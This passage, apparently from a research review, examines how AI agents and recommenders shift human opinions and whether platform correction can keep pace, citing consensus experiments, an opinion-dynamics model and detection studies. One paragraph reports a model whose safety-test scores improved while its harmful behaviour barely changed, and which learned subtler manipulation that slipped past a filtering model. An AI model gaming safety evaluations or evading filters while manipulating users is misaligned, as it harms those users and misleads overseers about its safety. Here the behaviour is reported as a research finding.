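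People also damped the agents' influence somewhat. When agents made up half the group or less, people were less willing to adopt a description they believed came from an AI, but when agents made up 75%, people were more willing to. Each group with 75% agents included only six people, so this reversal needs confirmation, but it would mean that the damping weakens when agents have the most influence.

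It is still unclear whether the change from human-led to agent-led consensus is a tipping point. The researchers tested only five proportions, which is too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. They also didn't add or remove agents during a session to test for hysteresis.

A theoretical model does predict jumps. Contucci, Kertész and Osabutey (2022), in *Human-AI ecosystem with abrupt changes as a function of the composition*, assume that people and AI agents influence one another in threes as well as in pairs. If only groups of three matter, and everyone is of the same kind, the average opinion satisfies

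$$m = \tanh(K m^2)$$

where $K$ is the strength of three-way influence. A slight leaning has almost no effect because squaring makes it tiny, so neutral stays stable at any strength. But once the strength exceeds about 2.02, a split of about 97% to 3% becomes the most probable state, and the model jumps there from an even split. With two kinds of participant, a small change in the share of AI agents can cause such a jump.

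For some settings of the model, the average opinion jumps twice as the share of agents rises. This loosely resembles the experiment, in which human-led consensus gave way to disagreement and then to agent-led consensus. But the resemblance only weakly supports the model, because Contucci and colleagues did not fit the model to data, it describes only the state a group eventually reaches, and its participants choose between two opinions instead of writing descriptions.

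### Can correction keep up with influence?

More capable systems can also help a platform find and reduce harm. Carroll and colleagues trained a model of simulated users on records of their past choices, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. A planner trained against this learned model, with the penalty on preference shifts, protected the simulated users almost as well as one trained directly on them. The learned model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it underestimated the damage. It put the unpenalized planner's value under users' original preferences at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08.

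Automatic detection of delusional messages is now practical on a large scale, though it still makes many mistakes. The language model that labeled the chat logs for Mehta and colleagues found about 80% of the user messages that human raters considered delusional, but about a third of those it flagged were false alarms. That is accurate enough to study patterns in nearly 400,000 messages, but a platform would want to combine evidence from many messages before intervening in a single conversation.

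Attempts to correct a system can also train it to evade correction. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, which barely reduced the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. A better filter would probably catch more of this manipulation, though a more capable optimizer would also search more thoroughly for kinds the filter still misses.

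Improving influence and correction equally can make a fading leaning grow. Suppose that a leaning keeps 90% of its size each day, recommendations add 15% of its present size, and the platform's corrections remove 10%. The loop gain is 0.95, so the leaning fades. If better technology triples both effects, the gain becomes 0.9 + 0.45 − 0.30, or 1.05, and the leaning grows. This happens because people's own forgetting, which removes the other 10% each day, doesn't improve with the technology. If correction is stronger than influence to begin with, the same improvement makes the loop more stable.

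No study described here has measured both rates on a live platform as its models improved. Chen and colleagues compared a weaker and a stronger model among real people, but the outcome was how participants described a shape. The other comparisons of capability used simulated users or groups made up only of AI agents. To get closer to an answer, a platform that replaces a model could keep the old one for a random group of users for several months, then compare how much the two groups' attitudes changed and how much harmful content its filters missed in each. Because the most vulnerable users may be a small minority, it would need to examine the largest individual changes as well as the averages.
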